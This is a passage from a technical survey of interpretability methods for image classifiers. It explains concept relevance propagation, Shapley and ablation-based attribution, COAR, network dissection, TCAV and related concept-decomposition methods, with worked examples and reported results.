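An LRP pixel map mixes together everything the network used. Achtibat and colleagues separate the parts with concept relevance propagation (CRP), which adds a mask to the backward pass:

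$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\; m_j R_j, \qquad m_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

To find what "fur" contributed to "dog", we start from the dog score and go back to the layer with the fur channel. There we set $m_j$ to 1 for that channel and 0 for the others, then continue back to the pixels. The resulting map shows where the fur evidence was, and its sum is the size of the contribution. Each map takes about one backward pass to compute.

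Units with similar activations can have opposite effects on a prediction. Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to examine four filters that all responded to buttons and keys. In a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons counted for "remote control" and a filter for keyboard layouts counted against it. In a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost exactly reversed. The fourth filter was active in both pictures but contributed almost nothing to either label, because the network used it mainly for "typewriter keyboard".

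They also investigated a picture of a safe whose heatmap highlighted a watermark. CRP traced this evidence to a group of filters for white strokes in written characters. Switching off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another, showed that they helped the prediction but did not decide it. One of the filters also supported the labels "whistle", "mop" and "screw", whose pictures often carry similar watermarks. It had legitimate uses too, such as detecting a puma's whiskers, so deleting it would harm predictions of other labels.

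In a user study with 25 people per method, participants judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier. Those using CRP were right 89.1% of the time when it had and 72.6% of the time when it had not. Those using integrated gradients were right 53.7% and 49.7% of the time, close to chance, but reported the highest confidence.

### Two units that do the same job

Leave-one-out ablation switches off a single unit and measures how far the score falls. It needs no gradients, but it takes one run per unit for every image, and it can miss the contributions of units that can substitute for each other. For example, if the score is max(*u*₁, *u*₂) and both units equal 1, switching off either one leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives each unit 0, even though switching off both reduces the score to 0.

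Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over every order in which the units could be switched on. If *u*₁ comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1 and *u*₂ adds nothing. If *u*₂ comes first, it gets the credit. Each unit therefore receives 0.5. In general, if *N* is the set of *n* units and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the units in *S* are on, unit *i* receives

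$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) justifies using the Shapley formula by three requirements. A unit that never changes the result gets a share of zero, interchangeable units get equal shares, and when two measures are added, each unit's share is the sum of its shares under the two measures. Only the Shapley formula meets all three requirements while dividing the entire total among the units.

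But Shapley values can't distinguish a unit with a backup from one that is indispensable. If the score is min(*u*₁, *u*₂), so that both units are necessary, each again receives 0.5. The table shows what happens with *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0.9, if both rise in proportion from zero:

| Measure | max: *u*₁ | max: *u*₂ | min: *u*₁ | min: *u*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient × activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
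| conductance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| leave-one-out | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Leave-one-out correctly gives the effect of deleting *u*₁, while the Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide credit. The leave-one-out effects don't add up to the score in either case. They total 0.1 for a score of 1 in the first case and 1.8 for a score of 0.9 in the second.

Large networks have backups too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for them in a transformer by removing the main components for a task and then measuring which others become more important. The probability that it ranked a real backup above a component that wasn't one was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model. More generally, how much a component contributes to an output can differ from how much the output depends on it. *reward-lens* (2026) compares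 the two in language models that score answers. In one such model, the components that added most to the final score tended to have slightly smaller effects when overwritten (average rank correlation −0.256), though this result comes from only a few examples.

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for real networks. Ghorbani and Zou worked with Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, so the number of possible subsets has more than 5,000 digits. They instead sampled random orders of the filters, skipping the part of each order where too few filters were on for the network to work. They also stopped sampling filters that were clearly inside or outside the top 100, which on a smaller network cut the samples needed for most filters from about 100,000 to under 10,000.

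Their *v* was the accuracy of the whole network, not the score for one photograph. Switching off the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off 20 lowered it to 8%. Switching off 20 random filters did not change accuracy. They also ranked filters for single classes. For "carousel", accuracy was 20% after removing the top ten filters by Shapley value and 64% after removing the top ten by conductance.

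### Four units and a ski resort

Bau and colleagues ran the best-known test of named units in their 2020 dissection study. For each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene classifier, they set the output to zero, did no retraining, and measured how well the network could still distinguish ski resorts from other scenes. The four units that mattered most had the labels "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree". They then switched off whole groups:

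| Units left on | Ski-resort accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| all but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Four of the 512 units account for more than half of the network's advantage over guessing. The last two rows also resolve the concern about backup units. If the 20 units had good substitutes, accuracy would have stayed high without them. If the ranking had missed important units because they could substitute for each other, accuracy would have dropped sharply with only the top 20 kept. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and tested on others, so the ranking was not fitted to the test set. The pattern held for the other scenes, with an average accuracy of 53.0% after removing the 20 most important units for each.

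These figures are averages over many pictures, so they show that the "snow" unit matters for recognising ski resorts, but not how much it contributed to the score of a particular photograph, such as one of a ski lift in summer.

Two years earlier, researchers had disagreed about whether such units matter at all. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured each unit's class selectivity, which compares its average activation for its favourite class, $\mu_{max}$, with its average for all the others, $\mu_{-max}$:

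$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A selectivity of 1 means that the unit responds to a single class. Switching off units one at a time showed that selective units were no more important than the rest. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, selective units were less important, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by switching it off. This suggested that the cat units and snow units researchers had studied were not especially important to the networks' predictions.

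Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was too coarse a measure of the damage. Switching off a unit for beds in a scene classifier lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and for "bedroom" by 15. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by just 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points. Some large drops would be expected by chance in the worst of 365 classes, but chance would not explain why the damaged classes matched what the units responded to.

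Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the original finding for overall accuracy, so both sides were right about what they had measured. But explaining why a classifier reported "bedroom" requires measuring the effect on that class. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a later experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training and found that networks could do without it. A network that does develop selective units may still rely on them.

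### Learning contributions from random ablations

Single-unit tests say little about what happens when many units change together. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, treat this as a prediction problem. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works on one picture at a time:

1. Switch off a random 5% or 10% of the network's components by setting their weights to zero, run the picture through the damaged network and record the output.
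2. Repeat this many thousands of times with different random sets.
3. Use linear regression to find one number per component such that the numbers of the components left on, plus a constant, come as close as possible to the recorded outputs.

If *A* is the set that was switched off, the fitted model is

$$f(A) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin A} w_i$$

and $w_i$ is the contribution of component *i*. The output *f* is the correct-class margin, which is the class score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. A positive margin means that the classifier is right. This choice builds in the contrast between labels. It also means that for a misclassified picture, the contributions explain the support for the right answer, not for the label that the classifier gave.

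| Network | Components | Switched off per run | Runs per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues tested the contributions on random sets of components that they had not used to fit the regression. For ResNet-50, the predicted and actual margins had an average correlation of 0.65. The best of the other methods, leave-one-out, reached 0.34, and conductance did poorly on all three networks. When they switched off 15% of the ResNet-18's components instead of the 10% used for fitting, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68.

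The comparison somewhat favors COAR, because it learned from the same kind of damage that the test used. A correlation of 0.65 also means that the contributions account for only about 42% of the variation in the margin, although that is impressive for a simple sum over 22,720 filters.

If each COAR run switches off each unit with probability α, regression gives each of the two redundant units in max(*u*₁, *u*₂) a contribution of α, because a unit matters only when the other is off. When α is 5%, the contribution is 0.05, close to the 0 that leave-one-out gives. When α is 50%, it is 0.5, which is the Shapley value. A COAR contribution therefore depends on how much of the network the researcher switches off, and researchers should report that fraction with it.

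Shah and colleagues then used the contributions to edit networks. They looked for components whose contributions differed most between the pictures they wanted to change and the pictures they wanted to leave alone, and switched those components off:

| Accuracy measured on | Components switched off | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chain-link fence", which the network should forget | 8 | 66% | 20% |
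| worst group of pictures in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| worst group of pictures in CelebA | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| pictures with a planted trigger | 25 | 37% | 84% |

The trigger was a blue square that they had added to half of the "airplane" training pictures, so that the network mistook the square for an airplane. In another test, they switched off three filters to correct a picture of a ballpoint pen that the network had labelled "keyboard". These edits usually changed overall accuracy little, though the CelebA edit lowered it by 5%. They also edited CLIP so that misleading text in a picture fooled it less often, which raised accuracy on such pictures from 51% to 89%. These edits are good evidence that the contributions identify influential components. But the components had no names, so COAR by itself does not show what the eight fence filters detected.

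Later work has applied the same approach in other settings. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) switches off 75% of a model's attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between positions) 10,000 times per example and fits a linear regression. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) groups hidden channels by their contributions instead of their activations. In a vision transformer, switching off these groups damaged the intended class more selectively than switching off groups based on activations, which in the deeper half of the network hurt other classes more than the intended one.

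COAR's main limitation is that it adds up separate effects. Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, name this as a weakness of many such methods and argue for measuring interactions. For two units, the interaction is

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

With both units at 1, this is −1 for max(*u*₁, *u*₂) and +1 for min(*u*₁, *u*₂), so it distinguishes the two cases, which Shapley values do not. Laatu and colleagues estimate a continuous version of this quantity for classifiers of particle collisions by fitting a second, more flexible model to the classifier's responses. Their method changes the inputs rather than internal components, so it does not replace COAR. *ProxySPEX* (2025) also learns interactions from random masks. It predicted outputs better than an additive regression when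 few runs were available, and it kept improving after the regression had stopped. But 22,720 filters form about 258 million pairs, so any such method must assume that only a few interactions matter.

### Ablation is not removal

Every measure that switches units off puts the network into states that may never have occurred in training. Switching off 5% of ResNet-50 disables 1,136 filters at once. Shah and colleagues note that this does not remove the components, because the later layers still receive a value from them, though an unusual one. They openly define COAR's task as predicting the effect of that disturbance, but a reader who sees "contribution" will probably take it to mean more.

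Suppose a "brightness" unit is always between 4 and 6 in ordinary pictures, and a later "night" unit outputs max(0, 4 − brightness), so it stays at zero. Setting the brightness unit to zero raises the night unit to 4, and the network behaves as if it had strong evidence of night. The score may then fall sharply, even though brightness contributed nothing to it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish these two effects as deletion, which takes away information, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Only deletion shows how much the network needed the unit. There are several common replacements for a unit's activation:

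- Zero ablation uses the value 0, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out is arbitrary from the model's side.
- Mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the activation from another, randomly chosen input.
- Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's proposal, uses the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

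Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(x)$ is the output with the component held at *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. A constant carries no information about the input, so any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond that from optimal ablation must come from spoofing. For the median component in GPT-2-small, a language model, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this argument, spoofing caused nearly 90% of the damage from zero ablation for that component.

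These proportions may not carry over to image classifiers. Ghorbani and Zou hold filters at their average to keep later layers close to normal, but Morcos and colleagues found that averages did more damage than zeros. This may be because many image units are at zero for most pictures. If a unit is at 10 for one picture in 20 and at zero for the rest, its average is 0.5, which it never takes, while zero is its normal state. For the brightness unit, however, zero does harm that the average of about 5 does not. No single replacement suits every unit, so a ranking that changes with the replacement is weak evidence of how much each unit contributes.

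Gradient methods and LRP don't switch anything off, but conductance still relies on dimmed pictures that may be just as unfamiliar to the network. The ski-resort accuracy result is less open to this objection than most results, because removing 492 units disturbed the network far more than removing the other 20 but lowered accuracy on that class much less.

### From contributions to a sentence

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, combine a measure of contribution with a labelling method to produce explanations in ordinary English. For a photograph and its predicted label, their system works as follows:

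1. LRP finds the ten units with the highest relevance for the prediction.
2. MILAN, the method that writes phrases from a unit's most activating pictures, describes each of them.
3. The system divides each unit's activation map into a grid of nine cells and keeps the cells where the activation exceeds half of its maximum. This gives positions such as "bottom-right corner".
4. GPT-4, a language model, turns the list of phrases and positions into text.

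For a picture that the classifier labelled "lakeside", the text listed water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom. "Volcanoes and mountains" is MILAN's description of what activates the unit in general, so the photograph may not have contained a volcano, even though the text reads as if it did.

The list passed to GPT-4 also omits contribution sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether water mattered twice or twenty times as much as the walkways. The system selects only the ten units with the highest relevance, so the list leaves out all the others, including units that counted against "lakeside".

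Wojciechowski and colleagues tested the explanations by asking people to read them and pick up to five units from a list of MILAN's descriptions. Switching off the chosen units changed the predicted label in 66% of cases, compared with 20% and 19% for two systems that write explanations without using the classifier's units. The label's probability fell by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.06 and 0.07. This is good evidence that LRP found influential units, but much weaker evidence that MILAN's descriptions were accurate, because the explanations and the list used the same phrases. If MILAN had described a trumpet unit as "noodle dishes", a reader could still have matched the phrase to the correct unit.

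The last step was fairly reliable. Human raters found invented information in 8% of the texts and omissions in 44%, but omissions were to be expected because GPT-4 had been told to summarise. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that both LRP and MILAN sometimes give incorrect results, and fluent text makes those errors harder to notice.

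## Splitting a class score into named concepts

Unit-labelling methods start with a unit and look for words that describe it. Researchers can also start with a list of concepts, such as "striped" or "hedge", and search the network's activations for each one. A concept can involve several units. If stripes raise some activations in a layer and lower others, that pattern of changes is a direction in the layer's activation space, and researchers can label it "striped".

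### Zebras and stripes

The best-known method of this kind is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. It finds a vector for "striped" in three steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things (30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record one layer's activations.
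3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its weights form the concept vector *v*, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets and points towards the striped side.

The next step is to measure how the "zebra" score responds to a small move in that direction. If $h_k(a)$ is the score for class *k* as a function of the layer's activations *a*, the response for picture *x* is the directional derivative

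$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's pictures for which this number is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

TCAV counts only the sign of each derivative, so a score of 0.9 for stripes does not mean that stripes supply 90% of the evidence. At the last layer, the gradient is the class's weights whatever the picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. For example, if the last layer has two units and the class weights are (3, 1), a "head" vector of (1, 0) gives a derivative of 3 and a "whiskers" vector of (0, 1) gives a derivative of 1, but both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.

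Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, and that vector's score may be high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a common variant that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures. In one layer of InceptionV1, "dotted" had a high score for "zebra", but the significance test removed it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important. With 500 runs, an average of 0.56 is enough to pass, so passing shows that an effect is consistent but not that it is large.

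TCAV can test concepts that are not among the output labels. Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for "fire engine" and "female" for "apron". They also trained networks on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong, then used accuracy on caption-free pictures to estimate whether each network relied on the caption or the object. TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for some of the same networks correctly identified whether the caption or the object was more important only 52% of the time.

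### An amount for one photograph

TCAV describes a whole class. To explain a single photograph, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add a location and an amount. Their concept vector is the average activation for the concept pictures minus the average for random pictures, reduced to one number $p_k$ per feature map. Adding up the photograph's feature maps with these weights, and setting negative values to zero, gives a concept map *M* that shows where the network detects the concept. The amount comes from integrated gradients computed on the feature maps:

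$$\text{Attr} = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} \sum_k p_k\, \text{IG}_{k,ij}$$

Here $\text{IG}_{k,ij}$ is what feature map *k* contributes to the class score at position (*i*, *j*), and all three quantities are rescaled first. A feature map's contribution counts only to the extent that the map is associated with the concept and the concept is present at that position. When a network labelled a photograph of an ox "dalmatian", the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

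De Santis and colleagues compared TCAV and Visual-TCAV on networks trained with small letter tags in some of the pictures. Raising the share of tagged training pictures from 25% to 100% made the networks much worse at recognising zebras that carried the tag for cucumbers. As accuracy fell, the TCAV score for that tag hardly changed, but its Visual-TCAV attribution rose.

These amounts still don't divide up the score, because "striped" and "mane" may both get credit for the same activations. De Santis and colleagues do not assume that attributions to different concepts add up. For classifiers with more than two classes, they also drop negative contributions, so a concept can never count against a label.

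### Dividing the class weights

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, get shares that do add up by dividing the class's weights before looking at any photograph. Let *w* be the list of last-layer weights for one output label and *a* the photograph's activations, so that the class score is $w \cdot a$ plus a bias. Suppose there are vectors $q_1, \dots, q_n$ for *n* concepts. Write *w* as a weighted sum of them plus a remainder *r*, and choose the coefficients $\beta_i$ that make *r* as short as possible:

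$$w = \beta_1 q_1 + \dots + \beta_n q_n + r$$

Multiplying both sides by *a* divides the score in the same way:

$$w \cdot a = \beta_1 (q_1 \cdot a) + \dots + \beta_n (q_n \cdot a) + r \cdot a$$

Each term except the last is one concept's contribution, and the last is the part of the score that the concepts do not explain. Dividing a term by $w \cdot a$ gives its percentage of the score. The coefficients are the same for every photograph, while $q_i \cdot a$ depends on how strongly the concept appears in a given photograph. Since *a* is an average over positions in the picture, each contribution also has its own heatmap.

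The concept vectors come from 660 objects and parts in Broden, the dataset used in the original network dissection. For each concept, Zhou and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect it at individual positions in the feature maps. They then built the list for each output label one concept at a time, adding whichever concept left the shortest remainder while keeping every coefficient positive. They required positive coefficients because people find negated concepts, such as "not a sofa", harder to understand.

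For a photograph that a network labelled "topiary garden", hedge contributed 21.0% of the score, palm 7.6%, tail 6.6%, brush 5.7%, sculpture 5.2%, sheep 4.5% and flower 3.4%. The remaining 46.0% was not attributed to any named concept. "Tail" and "sheep" would make sense if the bushes were clipped into animal shapes. In a "living room" example, wall contributed 24.8%, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%, while 40.2% was not attributed to any named concept.

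Both examples make the method look better than it does on average. For a ResNet-50 scene classifier, the mean remainder was 65.9%, so most of what the network used was outside the 660 concepts. Zhou and colleagues add that even a vast list might not bring the remainder to zero, since a network may rely on features that match no natural human concept. A strength of the method is that it measures this remainder.

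They tested the explanations on paid online raters. In the first experiment, raters saw two explanations of the same prediction by the same network and judged which was more reasonable. At least 40 people made 200 comparisons for each network and each pair of methods. For all four networks, raters on average preferred the named concepts to single heatmaps and to units labelled by network dissection. This is evidence that the explanations sound sensible, but not that they are true, because a faithful explanation would get a low rating if the network relied on something silly.

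In the second, more useful experiment, raters compared two networks that had made the same prediction, both explained by the same method. Using the named concepts, they could tell that ResNet-50 was more trustworthy than three weaker networks about as well as they could with Grad-CAM, or slightly better. In one example, the concept "airplane" contributed to the older VGG-16's correct prediction of a crosswalk.

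### The same score, split two ways

The percentages depend on which concepts are on the list. In the two-unit layer, the class weights are *w* = (3, 1), so a photograph with activations *a* = (1, 2) scores 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, with no bias. Suppose the list contains "head" = (1, 0) and "fur" = (0.6, 0.8). Only fur contributes to the second coordinate of *w*, so its coefficient is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Fur also contributes 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 to the first coordinate, so head's coefficient is 3 − 0.75 = 2.25.

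| Concept list | Coefficients | Contributions | Share of "head" |
|---|---|---|---|
| head, fur | 2.25, 1.25 | 2.25, 2.75 | 45% |
| head, whiskers | 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 60% |

In the second row, "whiskers" = (0, 1) replaces "fur", and the share of "head" rises from 45% to 60%, although the model and the photograph are the same. Both splits leave no remainder, so a small remainder does not show that the shares are right.

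Putting all three concepts on the list doesn't make the split unique. Any fur coefficient *t* between 0 and 1.25 gives a different exact split with no negative coefficients. Head contributes 3 − 0.6*t*, so its share can be anything from 45% to 60%. The rule that adds concepts one at a time doesn't settle the split either. It picks "head" first, because that leaves a remainder of length 1, compared with 1.8 for "fur" and 3 for "whiskers". Fur and whiskers then tie, since either reduces the remainder to zero.

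The problem arises because the vectors for head and fur are not at right angles, so part of *w* could be credited to either. Real concepts often overlap in this way. The last layer of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, so in any set of 660 concept vectors, some must be linear combinations of others.

The directional derivative for "head" is 3 in both rows because it does not depend on which other concepts are listed. But the derivatives for head and fur, 3 and 2.6, are not shares of the class score. A user can have either a number for each concept that ignores the rest of the list or a set of shares that add up to the score, and the two will differ when concepts overlap. A share such as "head 45%" depends on the list, so anyone who reports it should also report the list.

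### Labelled and unlabelled parts

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, approach the remainder differently. Their method begins with pictures in which people have marked each attribute, such as "sky" or "bed", as present or absent. A linear model then tries to reproduce the classifier's output labels from these marks alone, with a penalty that keeps the number of attributes small. Once that part is fixed, a second linear model may use the network's own features to improve the match:

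$$\text{explanation}(x) = W_A^{\top} A(x) + (U^{\top}V)^{\top} f(x)$$

$A(x)$ is the list of attribute marks for picture *x*, and $f(x)$ is the network's last-layer activations. Without a restriction, the second, unlabelled part could copy the network's last layer and explain everything, so *U* is limited to a few combinations of these activations. People can inspect the pictures that activate each combination most. Some combinations seemed to stand for castle-like buildings or bowling alleys, which were not on the attribute list.

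Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a ResNet-18 scene classifier at three levels of detail. "Explained" means the share of pictures for which the explanation gives the same output label as the classifier. The ceiling is the share that a linear model reaches on the same pictures using all the network's features.

| Output labels | Labelled attributes alone | With unlabelled features | Ceiling |
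|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (indoor, outdoor) | 95.7% | – | 97.7% |
| 16 scene groups | 46.2% | over 75% (8 features) | 78.0% |
| 365 scenes | – | over 70% (64 features) | – |

Six attributes were enough for indoor and outdoor scenes: sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling. With 16 scene groups, the labelled attributes reached only 59% of the maximum, and even this overstates how well they did across groups. They reproduced 99.0% of the classifier's "home/hotel" predictions but none of its predictions for seven of the other groups. With all 365 scenes, the classifier predicted 121 of them more than 25 times each, and the attributes alone never produced 46 of those 121.

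A two-way choice is easier to match by chance than a 16-way one, so part of the drop has nothing to do with the network. A more serious problem with the 95.7% figure is that the marks describe what is in the picture, not what the network detected. Outdoor pictures usually contain sky, so "sky" would predict the output of any accurate classifier, even one that used only the ground.

The ELUDE paper compares its method with the earlier one and says the earlier one explains 65.9% of a network, but in the original paper 65.9% is the remainder, the part that method leaves unexplained.

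### When the concept pictures change

Every method so far needs pictures that define the concepts, and the choice of pictures matters a great deal. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier twice, first with concept labels from the dataset ADE20K and then with labels from another, Pascal. A regression much like ELUDE's labelled part explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20K, and by plaything and road with Pascal. Network dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the dataset, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

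TCAV was no more consistent across datasets. For 32 concepts common enough in both Pascal and ADE20K, the vectors trained on the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Both sets of vectors still detected their concepts well. The datasets have different contents (dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20K pictures), so vectors trained on them can rely on different clues.

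Zhou and colleagues' method explained "bathroom" using toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that these concepts were harder to detect than the bathroom itself. They trained linear models to detect each concept from the features of an ImageNet network and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. Toilet scored 39.9, shower 18.8 and the others less, while the scene classifier scored 43.3 for "bathroom". Across all the Broden concepts the median was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scenes. It therefore seems unlikely that a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet.

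Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a concept must be easy to learn for an explanation based on it to be correct. I think that is too strong, because many weak clues can combine into a strong one. A majority vote of nine independent clues, each right 70% of the time, is right 90% of the time. The comparison is also uneven, since the network was trained to recognize scenes but not toilets. But the finding counts against any explanation that gives most of the credit to one or two concepts the network can barely detect.

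They recommend using concept pictures that resemble the training data, avoiding concepts that are harder to learn than the class, and showing people no more than 32 concepts. The limit comes from a study with 125 participants, who recognised 71.7% of the concepts in a picture when checking for 8 concepts and 56.8% when checking for 32. They admit that the first recommendation is hard to follow because few datasets have concept labels.

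### Vectors that point the wrong way

Two good detectors of the same concept can point in different directions because a linear classifier can use anything that helps separate the pictures. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show how this can make a TCAV score wrong. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activations of a two-unit layer, and something unrelated, such as lighting, adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best detector is (1, −1), because the lighting then cancels out. If a class has weights (1, 2), the concept raises the class score by 1, but a step along the detector's vector changes it by 1 − 2 = −1, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

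Pahde and colleagues instead use the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Lighting averages out if it is unrelated to the concept, so the result is (1, 0), the correct direction. In tests where they had inserted the concept themselves and knew its true direction, these vectors were closer to that direction than the older ones in every convolutional layer of VGG-16 on all three datasets. The older vectors were still better at detecting whether a concept was present.

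Averaging doesn't remove things that often appear with the concept. If most of the striped pictures show zebras, the difference of averages contains manes and grass as well as stripes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking all the pictures, with and without the concept, from a single class, and notes that this applies to both kinds of vector. This works for a plaster on a skin photograph but not for stripes on zebras, because there are no zebras without stripes.

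Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced the same confusion, using artificial pictures in which only triangles could be red. A network trained to find striped triangles then got a high TCAV score for "red". The network made no errors on the 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it was probably not relying on colour. The researchers also found a case where a cross shape scored as positive evidence in one layer and negative evidence in the next. They advise computing vectors in several layers and comparing the vectors of related concepts before trusting any of them. The choice of comparison pictures also affects the vectors' accuracy. For medical concepts in skin photographs, accuracy was 50% to 65% with random comparison pictures and 60% to 75% with pictures that experts had marked as lacking the concept.

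High accuracy does not show that a detector has learned its concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a detector for a concept such as "horse", collected pictures without a horse that it wrongly accepted, and trained a second detector to recognise those pictures. The second detector had never seen a horse labelled as one. Across 148 concepts, these second detectors identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary detectors and 50% for guessing. The two detectors' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

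Some of that similarity arises because the second detector was trained on pictures selected using the first. Even so, an accuracy of 81% is weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose checking whether the vector responds at the right place in the picture and whether it still works on deliberately difficult examples. Detectors that did not depend on the concept's position in the frame, or that learned from its outline, generally did better on these checks.

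*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses two directions for each concept, one to measure how much of it is present and one for its effect. In the lighting example, these would be (1, −1) and (1, 0). A concept's contribution is the amount in the picture minus the amount in an artificial baseline, multiplied by the concept's effect on the class score. The baseline is chosen so that the network is highly uncertain. The full split also includes a term for the baseline's concepts, a correction for imperfectly learned directions, and a remainder.

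### Judging the concepts together

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) assesses concepts together instead of testing them one by one. It measures the share of variation in a layer's activations, over a set of pictures, that each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the correct labels. It reports the variation that no concept explains as a remainder. When two concepts could account for the same variation, it assigns that variation to the stronger one.

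To test this, they trained skin-cancer classifiers on pictures in which they had added a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas. As that proportion increased, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then examined the network trained without lenses, using pictures in which lenses and melanoma were correlated. ICON correctly gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, while a linear detector gave it up to 12%. In a similar test with a timestamp that no network had trained on, ICON again stayed below 1%. Difference-of-averages vectors gave the timestamp about 9%, so Pahde and colleagues' repair does not solve this problem.

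ICON's advantage over other methods is in layers with many units. In simulations where the true shares were known, it misplaced about 22% of the total importance in the layer before the output, compared with 39% for the best of seven other methods. For the class score, it did no better than ordinary regression (15% against 14%).

ICON makes the split definite by adopting a rule for shared credit, but the rule can understate a concept's importance. If a network relies on both fur and whiskers, and the two usually appear together, the weaker of them will look less important than it is. That is probably a worthwhile tradeoff for finding shortcuts, where false alarms are the main problem. It is less suitable for explaining why a particular photograph got the label "cat", which shares of variation over many pictures can't explain anyway.

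Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, remove the need for a labelled dataset. For each output label, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for "cat", and CLIP estimates where each one appears in the training pictures. The method holds these maps, *S*, fixed and finds the concept vectors *W* that best rebuild the classifier's activations *A* from them:

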